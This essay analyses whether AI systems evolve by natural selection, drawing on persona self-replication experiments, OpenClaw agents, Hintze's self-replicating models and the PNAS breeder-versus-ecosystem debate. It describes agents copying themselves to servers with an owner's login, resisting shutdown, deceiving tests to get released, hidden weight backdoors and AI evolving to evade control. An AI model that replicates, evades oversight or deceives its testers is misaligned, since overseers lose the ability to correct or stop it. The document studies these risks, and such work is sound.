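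Exact copies of one model have identical weights, so the covariance between weights and fitness is zero. This holds even if some copies reproduce far more than others, for example because a customer clones one copy's server a million times. The copies may still behave differently, because a language model's output is usually sampled at random and different users ask for different things. But these differences do not change the weights, and a difference that nobody records is not passed on to later copies.

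Exact copying also preserves any differences that already exist. If a company runs three models with different goals, selection acts on them as it did on A and B, but exact copying can't produce a model with a fourth set of goals.

### Differences that survive exact copying

AI systems can still differ because people and the systems themselves change files between rounds of copying, and because not all systems start from the same file.

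| Source of difference | Do successors inherit it? | Can it reach goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes, if they come from the tuned file | Yes, directly |
| Edited instructions | Yes, if the text goes with the copy | Yes, within limits set by the weights |
| Accumulated memory | Yes, if they receive the notes | Sometimes, though many notes concern only facts and methods |
| Different developers | Largely, through reused data, methods and weights | Yes |
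| Redesign | Yes, if later systems build on the new design | Yes, possibly in a single step |

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. It changes the weights by the same process that gave the system its goals, and the tuned weights can be copied as exactly as the originals. A company can create two heritable types in an afternoon by tuning one assistant for sales and another for tutoring.

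Fine-tuning can also carry a character from one set of weights to another. *Persona self-replication experiment* (2026) describes a test with a character shared on Reddit, defined by instructions telling the model that it was made "to become" and not to serve. The researchers first trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to support the character. Then they had the character specify what a successor should keep. They turned the specification into fifty conversations with another model's help, and trained a fresh GPT-4o on those alone.

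To measure the result, the researchers removed the instructions and asked each model to rate how it would feel about switching to each of seven identities, from −2 to +2. The fresh GPT-4o rated the character 1.08 points below the average of the other six. The parent rated it 0.88 above, and the offspring 1.38 above. When they trained Meta's Llama on the same conversations, its preference for the character rose only from 0.25 to 0.42.

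The difference was therefore heritable, at least between copies of GPT-4o, but the evidence that it was a difference in goals is thin. Preferring one description of oneself is not the same as pursuing an outcome, and each condition had only four trials. In a separate test, the original character tried to pick out its own answers from pairs. It succeeded 29 times out of 50 when its offspring also had the instructions, little better than guessing, and 49 times when the offspring lacked them, which suggests that much of the character still depended on the instructions. The original character was also an unreliable judge. When its answers were paired with those of an untrained GPT-4o given the same instructions, it chose the other model's answers as its own 39 times out of 50.

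Instructions and memory are easier to change than weights. An instruction to keep a project running no matter what can change an agent's behavior from the next task onward, and every copy that receives it will act on it too. Many stored notes, such as where to find a password or which command failed last week, affect only what a system can do. These notes can still affect fitness, but selection on them would make a population more capable without changing its goals. If a note records a promise or a plan, however, the successor inherits something close to a goal. Freitas and Merkle list this risk for machines in general, writing that safety falls as replicators become able to pass more versatile memory to their offspring or exchange information with other kinds of replicators.

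Developers start from different data and different ideas of good behaviour, so their systems can differ in goals. As Hendrycks observed, these differences persist partly because developers reuse their own earlier work. However, there are far fewer developers than running copies. Selection among so few lineages favours whole combinations of traits and resources, so a goal may spread merely because its developer had the cheapest computers.

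Redesign allows the largest changes in goals. Yudkowsky describes a similar process in corporations, where people design complicated changes and bankruptcy only selects among them afterwards. He measures both contributions in bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities. A company that keeps six of fifty variants has supplied about three bits, while a page of instructions contains thousands. So if a redesigned system has an elaborate goal, most of that goal's content comes from the designer. An AI that designs its successor might deliberately give it the same goals, which would remove this source of variation.

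### Agents whose character is a text file

Variation arises most easily in agents whose distinguishing features are all in text that they can edit. The best-known example is OpenClaw, which became popular in early 2026. *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study of such agents, describes it as an open-source framework that connects language models to persistent memory, tools, scheduling and messaging. An agent's SOUL.md file describes its personality, and its MEMORY.md file holds information it has saved. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the framework automatically shows the model a file of standing instructions at every turn, which include reading the personality and memory files. An edit to either file can therefore affect everything the agent does afterwards.

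eggsyntax (2026), in *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post by a pseudonymous author, sets out how such an agent could reproduce. In the harmless version, a user called Alice tells her agent to copy itself to a rented server. While she sleeps, it uses her login to create the server, downloads the public OpenClaw software, copies over its personality files and starts the new instance. Only the files that make the agent distinctive have to move, and these come to about 50 kilobytes, roughly a twenty-millionth of a terabyte of weights. Neither agent needs weights of its own, since both can send their requests over the internet to a company that runs the model. The worrying version is the same except that no person controls the server, or nobody is paying attention.

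Alice now has two agents with the same personality and what eggsyntax calls quasi-goals, a term that sets aside whether language models really have goals. The two will soon differ. A mutation can be as simple as the model adding a line to its personality file or its history, and agents can also combine text from several sources. Even if the copying is exact, each agent keeps editing its files until it is next copied, and its offspring inherit the edits. In Levins and Lewontin's terms, transformational change in each agent creates the differences between agents that allow variational change in the population.

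Frequent editing also makes goals easier to lose, as reversion did for type B. If agents rewrite the line stating their main purpose in one copy out of ten, and never restore it, the line must provide a reproductive advantage of more than 11 per cent to persist. A habit that agents seldom rewrite needs a much smaller advantage. Text-file agents could therefore vary a great deal without building up any lasting change in their goals, for the reason Yudkowsky gave about corporations.

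Much of an agent's character also does not depend on its text. A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that Anthropic's model Claude shows a fairly limited range of characters whatever instructions it receives, unless someone is very good at getting around its training. Agents that rely on the same model share whatever dispositions its weights contain. If the provider replaces that model, they all change at once, without selection among the agents. An agent can switch to another provider's model, but *Persona self-replication experiment* reports that pasting a character's conversations into another model does not reliably reproduce the character.

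Little was known about how these agents behave over many rounds of copying when eggsyntax wrote in March 2026. Eggsyntax treated uncontrolled replication as a future danger, put the chance of serious harm from it during 2026 below 20 per cent, and knew of no good analysis of how capable and reliable OpenClaw agents were compared with their underlying models. Moltbook, a supposed social network for the agents, was poor evidence because people could have faked or prompted the posts. One user who ran an OpenClaw agent for research found it rather passive and said it kept asking for permission. Such reports suggest that the mechanism for inheritance exists, but they do not establish that any inherited goal has spread through it.

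### Objections to Yudkowsky, and whether they reach goals

The idea that a construction fault could pass from parent to offspring predates Yudkowsky's essay. Freitas and Merkle quote Chris Phoenix's warning that a badly built robot arm might build other arms with the same fault, even from an unchanged blueprint. They also quote Yudkowsky, who compared such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. By 2007 he had argued that a helpful fault would spread too slowly to matter. Suppose a device copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and a fault saves it one carbon atom and cuts the time to 999.99999 seconds. Devices with the fault would need about 10,000 years to grow from a tenth of the population to half, but the whole population would run out of atoms within days.

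A missing carbon atom affects only how the machine functions. The objection is more serious for AI because a check on the weights misses text that can also affect an agent's goals, and the effect of that text on copying need not be tiny. For example, two agents may have identical, verified weights while one has a note on where to find free servers and the other has an instruction to stay on its owner's machine. Yudkowsky dismissed prions because their covariance with reproduction would be so small, but that reason does not apply to an agent's notes.

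Another objection applies even if copying is exact. The commenter who imagined a nanomachine without an off-switch also brought up the economist Robin Hanson's space colonizers, who burn shared resources as they spread. They might gain little complexity through evolution, but if one type spreads faster, it will eventually dominate the frontier even if it was very rare at the start. The objection concerns goals because colonizers can differ in how willing they are to use up what others need. Encryption would not prevent this, because it would preserve the rare type as faithfully as the others. The people who release the first systems would have to make sure that none of them was of that type.

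A third commenter doubted that designers would keep using encrypted instructions, since constant decryption takes a lot of computation and a machine that can't change can't adapt to new threats. The commenter noted that computer viruses already use encryption for the opposite purpose, to hide from defences, and are often designed to alter themselves after decrypting. AI systems can likewise begin as verified copies and then undergo any change their owners find useful.

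*Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, an essay posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the broadest objection. It concerns AI that could maintain itself and the factories that make its hardware without people. The essay accepts that a stored copy can correct a flipped bit, but argues that Yudkowsky thinks too narrowly about where variation comes from. A learning system constantly writes new code for itself, and machines can pass code to existing machines without waiting for a new generation. Hardware also varies because manufacturing is never perfectly uniform, and parts that happen to work better may help produce more parts like themselves. On this view, even a single worldwide AI is a population of components.

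Yudkowsky's argument requires only that variants' advantages be too small or too short-lived to add up, which may well be true of slight differences between chips. Such differences also affect function far more than goals. The essay overstates what he needs when it argues that denying evolution here means assuming that not one of quadrillions of variants has any advantage. Its point that fitness depends on context supports him. The sickle-cell gene variant, for example, protects people where malaria is common and harms them elsewhere. If advantages keep reversing like that, one of his conditions, a persistent link between a trait and reproduction, is harder to meet.

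*Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* makes the stronger argument about learning. A change that a system learns can be large, useful and aimed at a purpose from the start, without thousands of generations of random mutation. It can also alter the system's goals, and exact copying will then preserve it. Learning also makes checking harder. A developer who expects every new version to have a new hash learns nothing from seeing one, because a hash can show that a file has changed but not whether the change matters. The essay notes that someone can alter a network's weights so that it misbehaves only when a particular input appears, and that finding such a change can be computationally intractable.

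## Experiments with language models that reproduce themselves

In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), Arend Hintze of Dalarna University in Sweden tested whether a language model's copying errors can supply the differences that selection needs, using networks small enough to train from scratch in every generation. Hintze wanted to know whether language models could count as alive under the Darwinian definition, which requires something to reproduce itself and meet Lewontin's conditions for selection. A bus timetable that engineers improve by selecting among random variants doesn't qualify, because it can't copy itself. Hintze concludes that a language model can qualify, though like a virus it depends on machinery that its surroundings supply.

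The work is a preprint by a single author, Hintze. An AI coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the replicating programs, ran every experiment and helped analyse the data, and Hintze reviewed its work. All but one of the models have between about 10,000 and 1.2 million weights, whereas a large commercial model has hundreds of billions. Hintze measured how well the models copied themselves and performed certain tasks, but not what goals they had, so any lesson about goals is an inference.

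Hintze compares five ways in which a language model could reproduce.

| Mode | What the successor inherits | Where differences come from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The weights, exactly | Nowhere | Cannot evolve |
| Writing out a program that trains the successor | The program's text | Slips in writing it out | Evolves |
| Copying the weights with random changes | The weights | The random changes | Dies out, freezes or stalls |
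| Teaching a new model | The program and some of the parent's knowledge | Slips in writing, gaps in learning | Program copied well, knowledge only in part |
| Copying the weights and fine-tuning the copy | The weights and a training text | Changes to the training text | Not tested |

### A text that is also a program

In the mode that Hintze studied most, the inherited material is a text of a few kilobytes that is also a computer program. The program runs in a sandbox, an isolated area of a computer, and trains an untrained network to reproduce the text. The sandbox then prompts the trained network, and whatever the network writes becomes the next generation's program. Mutations occur because the network chooses its characters partly at random and sometimes writes a wrong one. As in von Neumann's design for a self-copying machine, the text serves both as instructions to carry out and as something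 to copy.

The sandbox treats all programs alike and never edits them. It also blocks them from accessing the network or reading each other's files, which protects the host computer and prevents a successor from simply copying its parent's weights.

Hintze first followed one lineage for three generations. Of each parent's 20 offspring, 14 or 15 were exact copies and the rest were broken, because nearly any random change to a program's code stops it from working. To test whether mutations could be inherited, Hintze added comments, which are text that the computer skips. One mutation in a comment then appeared in all 20 offspring of the program that carried it, and in all 20 offspring of one of those offspring.

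Thomas Ray had to work around the same brittleness when he built Tierra. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) explained that hardly any of the possible programs in ordinary machine code work. He therefore made Tierra a virtual computer with a language of only 32 instructions, which he designed to tolerate changes. The virtual computer also confined the programs, since they were only data on the real machine.

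Tierra's programs evolved far more variety than Hintze's have. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray reports that tens of thousands of self-copying types evolved from one ancestor 80 instructions long. After the first parasites appeared, hosts evolved immunity to them, parasites evolved ways around that immunity, and then other programs evolved to use parasites to reproduce themselves. One reason for the difference is that Tierra's programs shared a memory and could use each other's code. Hintze's sandbox prevents this, so programs there could evolve to copy themselves better but could not exploit each other.

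Writing a replicator of this kind takes a capable model. Hintze described what the sandbox does to 34 models and asked each to write a program. Five of the nine flagship models and two of the seven mid-sized models with public weights succeeded, but none of the eighteen models that Hintze ran locally did. The smallest successful model had 27 billion weights.

### Selection for copying well

To observe selection, Hintze needed a replicator that could still improve. The new starting program had 48 short lines that set the conditions of its own training, such as the network's size and learning speed, and that could mutate without breaking the program. Hintze chose settings that made the network memorise badly, so only about 5.5 per cent of offspring were exact copies.

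One hundred such programs then competed. In each generation, every program received the same amount of computation, used some of it for its own training, and used the rest to produce offspring, each of which took a fixed amount. The sandbox drew the next hundred programs at random from all the offspring. A program could gain a larger share of the population by copying itself more accurately or by training with less computation, and Hintze applied no other test.

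Over 16 generations, average copying fidelity rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent, largely because of two mutations. Each deleted a line break, which joined two of the program's 48 lines and disabled them. The first mutation widened the network slightly, and the second made it learn two and a half times as fast. All 88 working programs in the last generation had both mutations.

The starting program could produce 24 offspring, one or two of them exact copies. The first mutation made training take more resources, so a program carrying it had only 21 offspring, but 12 were exact. A program with both mutations had 25 offspring, 21 of them exact. The replacement rate, which decided whether type B could persist in the data centre, thus rose from about 1.3 to 12 and then to 21, while the number of offspring hardly changed. This is a single population, and only 7 to 12 of its 100 programs worked in generations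 1 to 3, so chance could have ended it early. But the advantages of the two mutations are far too large for chance to be a likely explanation of their spread.

In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by speed, so programs whose training took less computation had more chances to reproduce. In generation 17, a variant with broken settings, which barely trained its network, took 99 of the 100 places as a parent. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. The variant ranked highest by Hintze's rule but had a fitness of zero. If Hintze had been able to replace the dead programs from a backup, as a company could, the rule would have kept favouring the same useless variant.

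Selection for survival can also produce behaviour that nobody asked for. In *Evolutionary self-replication as a mechanism for producing artificial intelligence*, Schmidgall and Hays (2021) had small neural networks play video games with no score to maximise. At every moment a network stayed alive, the environment had some chance of making a mutated copy of it. In Space Invaders, the game and the network's life both ended when the last alien died. The networks that came to dominate the population shot every alien but one and then dodged its fire. Of the experiments here, this comes closest to showing a change in what systems pursue, though a network of 32 hidden neurons has a goal only in a weak sense.

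### Content that selection ignores

Following populations for hundreds of generations was too expensive, so Hintze followed single lineages instead. At each step a few offspring competed, and the best of them replaced the parent, even if the parent was better. The text of each of three lineages also included an abridged short story, a list of 100 facts, or a controller for a simple game.

In the game, an agent must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. It has a blind spot between its sensors, so it has to remember what it saw a moment before to tell the two sizes apart. The controller was a row of 64 letters, and Hintze selected on its score alone. A random controller handles about 47 per cent of the blocks correctly, and the best one without memory handles 77.5 per cent. The lineage beat that figure within 8 steps and played perfectly at step 107, after an hour and a quarter on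 one graphics processor.

This speed depended on how Hintze designed the program. It trained its network so that only its predictions of the controller's letters were uncertain, so about four of the 64 letters changed in each copy while the copying code mostly stayed intact. An ordinary program that mutated the same letters without a language model did about as well. The text-file agents described earlier have a similar division, since they edit their personality files but run on software they download unchanged. If their goals are in the part that varies, selection could change those goals quickly without damaging the agents' ability to copy themselves.

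Content decayed when Hintze didn't select for it. In the second lineage, 26 of the 100 fact lines mutated in 300 steps. In the first, the story lost its title and then parts of words, and two deletions cut it from 2,141 bytes to 1,282. The deletions may not have been neutral, because this lineage was under selection for efficient copying and a shorter text takes fewer resources to copy. The same pressure cut the resources needed per copy more than 20,000-fold and removed the network's attention layer, which lets a language model relate one passage to another but isn't needed to recite a memorised text.

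Even the copying machinery decayed where selection didn't prevent it. In the lineage that learned the game, a mutation at step 2 doubled the resources needed for each copy and persisted because Hintze wasn't selecting on resource use there. At step 97, the part that varied the controller damaged itself and could no longer write three of its twelve letters.

Hintze calls this decay drift. Its main source is transmission change, in the form of copying errors that selection does nothing to remove.

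A goal could decay in the same way. In the facts lineage, each line of the text had about a one in 1,000 chance of changing per step. If one line had been an instruction to ask the owner before spending money, and it had no effect on copying, half of all such instructions would have changed after roughly 700 steps. These figures come from one small set-up. Even at that rate of change, the error-threshold calculation implies that a copying advantage of just over 0.1 per cent would be enough to preserve the line in a large population.

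Damage to the wording also doesn't always change what a system does. After 300 steps the lineage still answered 84 of the 100 questions, so at least ten of the 26 altered lines must still have produced the right answer. Most of the errors were in the questions. But the errors in Hintze's experiment changed single characters, whereas an agent that rewrites its own notes generally produces readable sentences. Such an agent could turn an instruction to ask before spending into an instruction to ask before spending large sums, which is an intact but different goal.

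### Why selection can switch off its own supply of variation

Hintze next had each network pass on its weights. The network wrote a program that copied those weights, changing a few at random. This takes little compute because only the first network needs training. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations, selecting networks by their performance on the block game.

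On average, the working networks improved only from 50 per cent of blocks to between 57 and 60 per cent, and then stopped improving. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out in what biologists call a mutational meltdown. The copying code made up most of the text that the networks wrote, so most mutations that affected the text damaged the copying, and these harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection could remove them.

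Twelve populations at that rate survived because they stopped mutating. Each population independently evolved networks that wrote two wrong characters in the line that altered the weights. This turned the rest of the line into a comment, so the program copied the weights exactly. When Hintze tried to prevent this by giving exact copies a fitness of zero, all 80 populations under the new rule died out.

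Exact copying spread because it leaves more working offspring, which can happen without any program preferring exact copies. If two programs are equally fast, but one of them mutates and a tenth of its offspring are broken, the other leaves 1.11 times as many working offspring. Type B had the same advantage over type A, so exact copying would also go from a tenth of the population to half in 21 generations. The program that mutates could win only if one of its mutants was a big enough improvement and appeared soon enough.

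Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, had found the same pressure in Avida, a later system modelled on Tierra. Avida's programs copy themselves instruction by instruction and run faster if they can compute logical functions. Clune and colleagues first fixed the mutation rate at 15 values and let populations evolve for about 15,000 generations. The populations adapted most at about 4.6 mutations per program per generation, a rate at which fewer than one offspring in a hundred is an exact copy. Then they let the rate itself evolve. It ended far below 4.6 wherever it started, and populations that began above the best rate passed through it without settling there. These populations ended about ten orders of magnitude less fit than those at the best fixed rate, and populations that began with a low rate ended about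 thirteen orders of magnitude less fit.

In direct competition, programs that never mutated drove otherwise identical programs that did to extinction in all 50 runs, each time in fewer than 40 generations. The losing programs mutated at the rate that was best in the long term and would have adapted further, but they died out before they could benefit.

The mutation rate that evolves depends on how hard improvements are to reach. Biologists picture fitness as a landscape in which a population on one hill may have to cross a valley of worse variants to reach a higher hill. When Clune and colleagues built landscapes with no valleys or only narrow ones, the mutation rate settled close to the best long-term value, but with wide valleys it fell well below that value. They also ran 250 contests in which one type of program had a quarter of the best rate. That type took over 24 times when the useful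 mutation had not yet appeared, and never when a program of the other type already had it. The process reinforces itself, because a lower mutation rate means a longer wait for the next improvement.

In living things, mutation rates don't fall all the way to zero. The geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked in 1937 why mutations happen at all if most of those with any effect are harmful. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026) discusses two current answers. Beyond some point, a further reduction may help so little that chance outweighs selection, particularly in small populations. More accurate copying may also have drawbacks, such as the time and energy that cells spend on checking and repair. Neither kept mutation above zero in Hintze's twelve populations, because accurate copying had no such drawbacks for them and a two-character change removed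 all mutation at once, without a series of ever smaller gains.

Selection can also favour higher mutation rates. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* notes that a gene that raises the mutation rate can spread along with the beneficial mutations it causes. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reports laboratory populations whose mutation rates quickly evolved both up and down. Fast-changing surroundings seem to favour more mutation. According to *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model*, simulated proteins in a study by Earl and Deem evolved larger mutational changes when their environment shifted faster or further. People often change what they require of AI systems, which might favour lineages that keep varying. But a lineage that has switched off its mutation has almost no way to evolve it back, because its offspring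 no longer differ from their parents.

How far this applies to AI agents depends on whether inherited changes do more harm than good. Random changes to weights are mostly harmful, so selection favours exact copying. But changes that an agent makes after learning something may be useful more often than not, in which case agents that keep changing could leave more descendants than agents that stay fixed.

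### Teaching a child model

Hintze's last experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest ordinary pre-trained language models available. It has 0.6 billion weights, and the Chinese company Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A short text could not contain what such a model has learned, so Hintze had the parent generate a large body of text, then trained a blank network of the same design to match the parent's predictions on that text and on the replicating program. The parent was too weak to write that program, so Hintze had first trained it to output one from memory.

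The child learned the program well. After about a billion tokens, most of its offspring programs worked, and many were exact. It acquired much less of its parent's knowledge. After two billion tokens, it had recovered about a third of the parent's margin over chance on seven standard benchmarks. For example, if guessing scores 25 per cent on a test and the parent scores 55, a child that recovers a third of the margin scores 35. Hintze's preferred curve levels off at about 41 per cent of the margin however much text the parent supplies, but a straight line fits the data equally well, so the ceiling is uncertain.

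The child matched its parent best on the kind of text the parent writes unprompted, and it kept more of the facts the parent was surest of. In the Price equation, such systematic losses count as directional change during transmission. If goals behave like facts, a disposition that a model seldom shows, such as how it acts in an emergency, would be among the first to be lost, regardless of what selection favoured. The persona experiment needed far less text, but its offspring started from an already trained model, whereas Hintze's child was trained from scratch.

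Hintze measured only one generation of children, although one child's program went on to train a grandchild. Each child took about two days on a rented data-centre processor or three on a good consumer graphics card. Better copies would need far more text, and Hintze estimates that teaching 100 children on ten billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one such card. At present, models small enough to copy by teaching can't write a replicator, and the smallest model that can is 45 times the size of Qwen3-0.6B.

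Tiny replicators need little enough compute to evolve now, and Hintze warns that someone could select them for exploiting a security weakness instead of for catching blocks. For large models, the untested mode in the table looks more practical. Each model would copy its weights exactly, which preserves its knowledge, and then fine-tune the copy on an altered version of a text it had inherited. Hintze knows of no experiment in which such a text has been inherited, mutated and selected.

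## Who decides which AI systems are copied

Hintze's block game is an example of directed selection, in which people decide which systems get copied, either directly or by setting a test. Hintze's competition among 100 self-copying programs is close to autonomous selection, in which no one chooses and systems become common by obtaining resources and copying themselves.

People can choose which AI systems are copied, do the copying, do both, or do neither. *Real-World Robot Evolution* sorts evolving robots in the same way, by whether people help with selection and whether they help with reproduction. A company that releases new versions of its best-selling assistant does both. A company that lets agents copy themselves but deletes the copies that fail a test only chooses. An engineer who duplicates every agent still running at midnight only copies, and may end up with agents that are hard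 to switch off. In Tierra, people did neither once Ray had started it.

### Darwinian spaces

Lewontin's three conditions can hold in all four combinations, so they don't show how much control people have. Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* makes finer distinctions by placing populations in an imaginary space with several dimensions. The populations that fit Darwin's theory best sit close together, and marginal cases lie further out. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich use this "Darwinian space" in *The Selfish Machine?* to argue that AI development is far from the standard case. Their examples of marginal cases include empires, which grow at unequal rates without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses, which leave unequal numbers of copies but don't mutate.

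| Dimension | Standard natural selection | AI development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying fidelity | High, with occasional mutations | Exact for weights, lower for text that agents edit |
| Kind of variation | Mostly small, undirected changes | Often large changes that engineers design |
| Smoothness of the fitness landscape (do small changes have small effects?) | Fairly smooth | Mixed: small changes to weights usually matter little, but one wrong character can break a program |
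| Reproductive specialisation (do only some parts pass anything on, as eggs and sperm do?) | High | High if every copy comes from a master file, low if agents copy their own edited notes |
| Dependence on intrinsic features (does success come from a member's own traits?) | High | Partial, since a developer's money and customers also count |
| Line of inheritance | From one or two parents | Tangled, since developers borrow from each other |
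| Direction by intelligent agents | None | Strong, both in making variants and in choosing among them |

Boudry and Friederich don't say where AI falls on smoothness, specialisation or intrinsic features. The entries for those three follow from how people currently build, copy and sell models. Boudry and Friederich also leave copying fidelity open, because they can't tell whether future mutations will come mainly from copying errors or from designers. Copying errors hardly matter, at least for model weights.

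Boudry and Friederich give more weight to the way AI systems inherit traits from rivals as well as from their own predecessors. If every company adopts a rival's training method within a year, the method becomes common without the rival's systems displacing anyone else's. In the Price equation, this is transmission change, not selection. Boudry and Friederich conclude that natural selection weakens when developers share improvements freely. But they also note that bacteria often pass genes to bacteria that aren't their offspring. Since bacteria are a central case of evolution, mixed inheritance can't support much of the argument by itself.

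Boudry and Friederich care most about the dimension of intelligent direction. Aircraft engineers understand enough physics to predict which changes will help, so they can make large improvements without trying thousands of random changes. Intelligent direction can affect both which variants appear and which survive, and Boudry and Friederich think its effect on survival matters more. For example, a breeder who works only with random mutations still decides what the breed will be like by choosing which animals reproduce.

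### Why breeding need not produce selfishness

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Animals that regain that control have gone feral. House cats are a borderline case because most choose their own mates.

Wild animals that protect themselves and gather resources leave more offspring in almost any environment, so selfish behaviour evolves often. Under domestication, the number of offspring depends on what the breeder wants. People killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became meek and obedient. The dogs met all of Lewontin's conditions, since they varied, inherited their temperaments and reproduced unequally, yet selection made them less selfish. Boudry and Friederich therefore reject Hendrycks's argument from those conditions that competition will favour selfish AI. The argument also requires blind selection, and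 Hendrycks had set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology.

AI systems are still domesticated, in that people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-5 did not arise from slightly different copies of GPT-4 competing in the wild. Boudry and Friederich expect people to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking, but they don't claim that domesticated systems are safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Breeders also make mistakes, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

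A market could still produce systems that no single company wanted. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation became safer under fierce competition because passengers cared about safety and governments regulated it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses than an aeroplane and its makers understand it less well, but they see no reason why either difference would favour selfishness in particular.

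A selfish system that understands the test might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that only a system that was already selfish would do this, so the argument is circular. They add that a Darwinian version would require each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers ever selecting against it. Their reply works against the claim that selection *creates* selfishness, but less well against the claim that selection spreads it, because training might produce a few selfish systems for unrelated reasons. A fault can also stay hidden without the system having any motive to hide it. Suppose half of a company's faulty systems have an obvious fault, which its test catches nine times in ten, and half have a subtle one, which the test catches one time in ten. Ninety per cent of the faulty systems that pass will then have the subtle fault, whatever their goals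 are.

Boudry and Friederich think that advanced AI systems might plan their own evolution, so selection would not have to become blind if people lost control of reproduction. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, call this agent-directed evolution. They trace the idea to a 1991 essay in which Farmer and Belin argued that control over the evolution of artificial organisms could pass from people to the organisms.

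### The exchange in PNAS

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the breeder's control is much less secure. Their paper "Evolvable AI: Threats of a New Major Transition in Evolution" appeared in PNAS in April 2026. Its abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, contrasts "breeder" scenarios with "ecosystem" scenarios, which correspond closely to directed and autonomous selection. The three researchers write that in ecosystem scenarios, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. Boudry and Friederich would agree with most of that, but the two sides disagree about whether breeding can stay under control and how close AI is to an ecosystem.

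The paper argues that farmers selected animals and plants for traits that don't affect a farmer's ability to control their reproduction. Breeding a cow to give more milk, for example, doesn't make it harder to control. Developers, however, select AI systems for cognitive ability, which also makes the systems better able to deceive people and escape their control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The summary adds that an organism doesn't need superior intelligence to manipulate another, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals and has no intelligence at all.

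Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also question who the breeder is. They write that selection looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology" once a developer has published a model's weights, because users, hobbyists and competitors can then all copy and modify the model, and each selects for something different. A developer may select for docility, a platform for engagement, and a criminal for skill at attacking computers.

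Boudry replied in the same journal with "Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat", and sets out the arguments at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He says that having many breeders is different from having none. Thousands of medieval farmers, each following their own preferences, produced crop varieties and dog breeds without a central plan. If anything, he argues, such varied preferences make it less likely that AI systems will all converge on one selfish type. And if a company breeds an AI to be addictive, the harm comes from the company's wish for profit, as it does with cigarettes.

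That argument is persuasive where breeders know what they are selecting for. But Darwin also described "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed without meaning to by keeping the animals they like. Thousands of hobbyists who each keep whichever agent needs the least attention could together favour agents that restart themselves and find their own servers. Their other preferences might cancel out, but this one wouldn't because they all share it.

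The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which a language model rewrites the code of a software agent, and the new version can become the parent of further versions. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry present it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry objects that an agent's chance of becoming a parent depends largely on its scores in coding tests that people chose. He seems right, because the system automates the production of variants but people still decide what counts as success.

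Boudry's answer on cognitive ability is weaker. He notes that chess programs became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can't copy files or rent a server, as many agents can, so its skill gives it no way to escape. More fundamentally, he argues that ability doesn't supply a motive, and that a desire for self-preservation must come either from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. That may be true of a drive that starts from nothing, but a tendency that some systems already have can spread within a few dozen generations, as type B did in the data centre.

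Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even careful breeding can fail, because developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and behavioural tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that this carries some risk but notes that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia. The comparison holds for ordinary faults but is less reassuring for rare ones, because one bad dog can harm only a few people, while a company may run a million copies of a bad model.

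Boudry also denies that language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth's wing pattern misleads birds because moths with that pattern left more descendants, but he says that whether a deployed model is copied in the future doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. This goes too far, because developers release the versions that pass their tests, and a version that passes by deceiving its testers may be copied millions of times instead of a more honest one. Still, one such release would be a single step of selection, and he is right that nobody has shown deception building up over many steps.

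Much of the remaining dispute is about timing and precaution. Müller and colleagues want immediate regulation because the worst outcome would be irreversible. Boudry replies that precaution has downsides too, but he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. He also thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose.

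### Organisms that escaped control

A commenter on Boudry's essay observes that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. AI systems that developers had selected for docility might likewise stay docile for some time after escaping. This founder effect lasts only as long as docility doesn't reduce the number of copies. If docile agents shut down when asked and others don't, the docile ones will become rarer.

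Feral animals can find food without anyone's permission, but a large AI model needs expensive computers, and somebody owns them and pays for the electricity. An escaped system would have to steal computing power, earn money to rent it or persuade someone to provide it.

Drug-resistant microbes are a less reassuring case. According to the National Academies, penicillin easily cured most *Staphylococcus aureus* infections when it became available in the mid-1940s. Bacteria have since evolved powerful defences against all but the newest antibiotics. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect AI systems to evolve ways to evade control too, because any imperfect control favours the systems that evade it.

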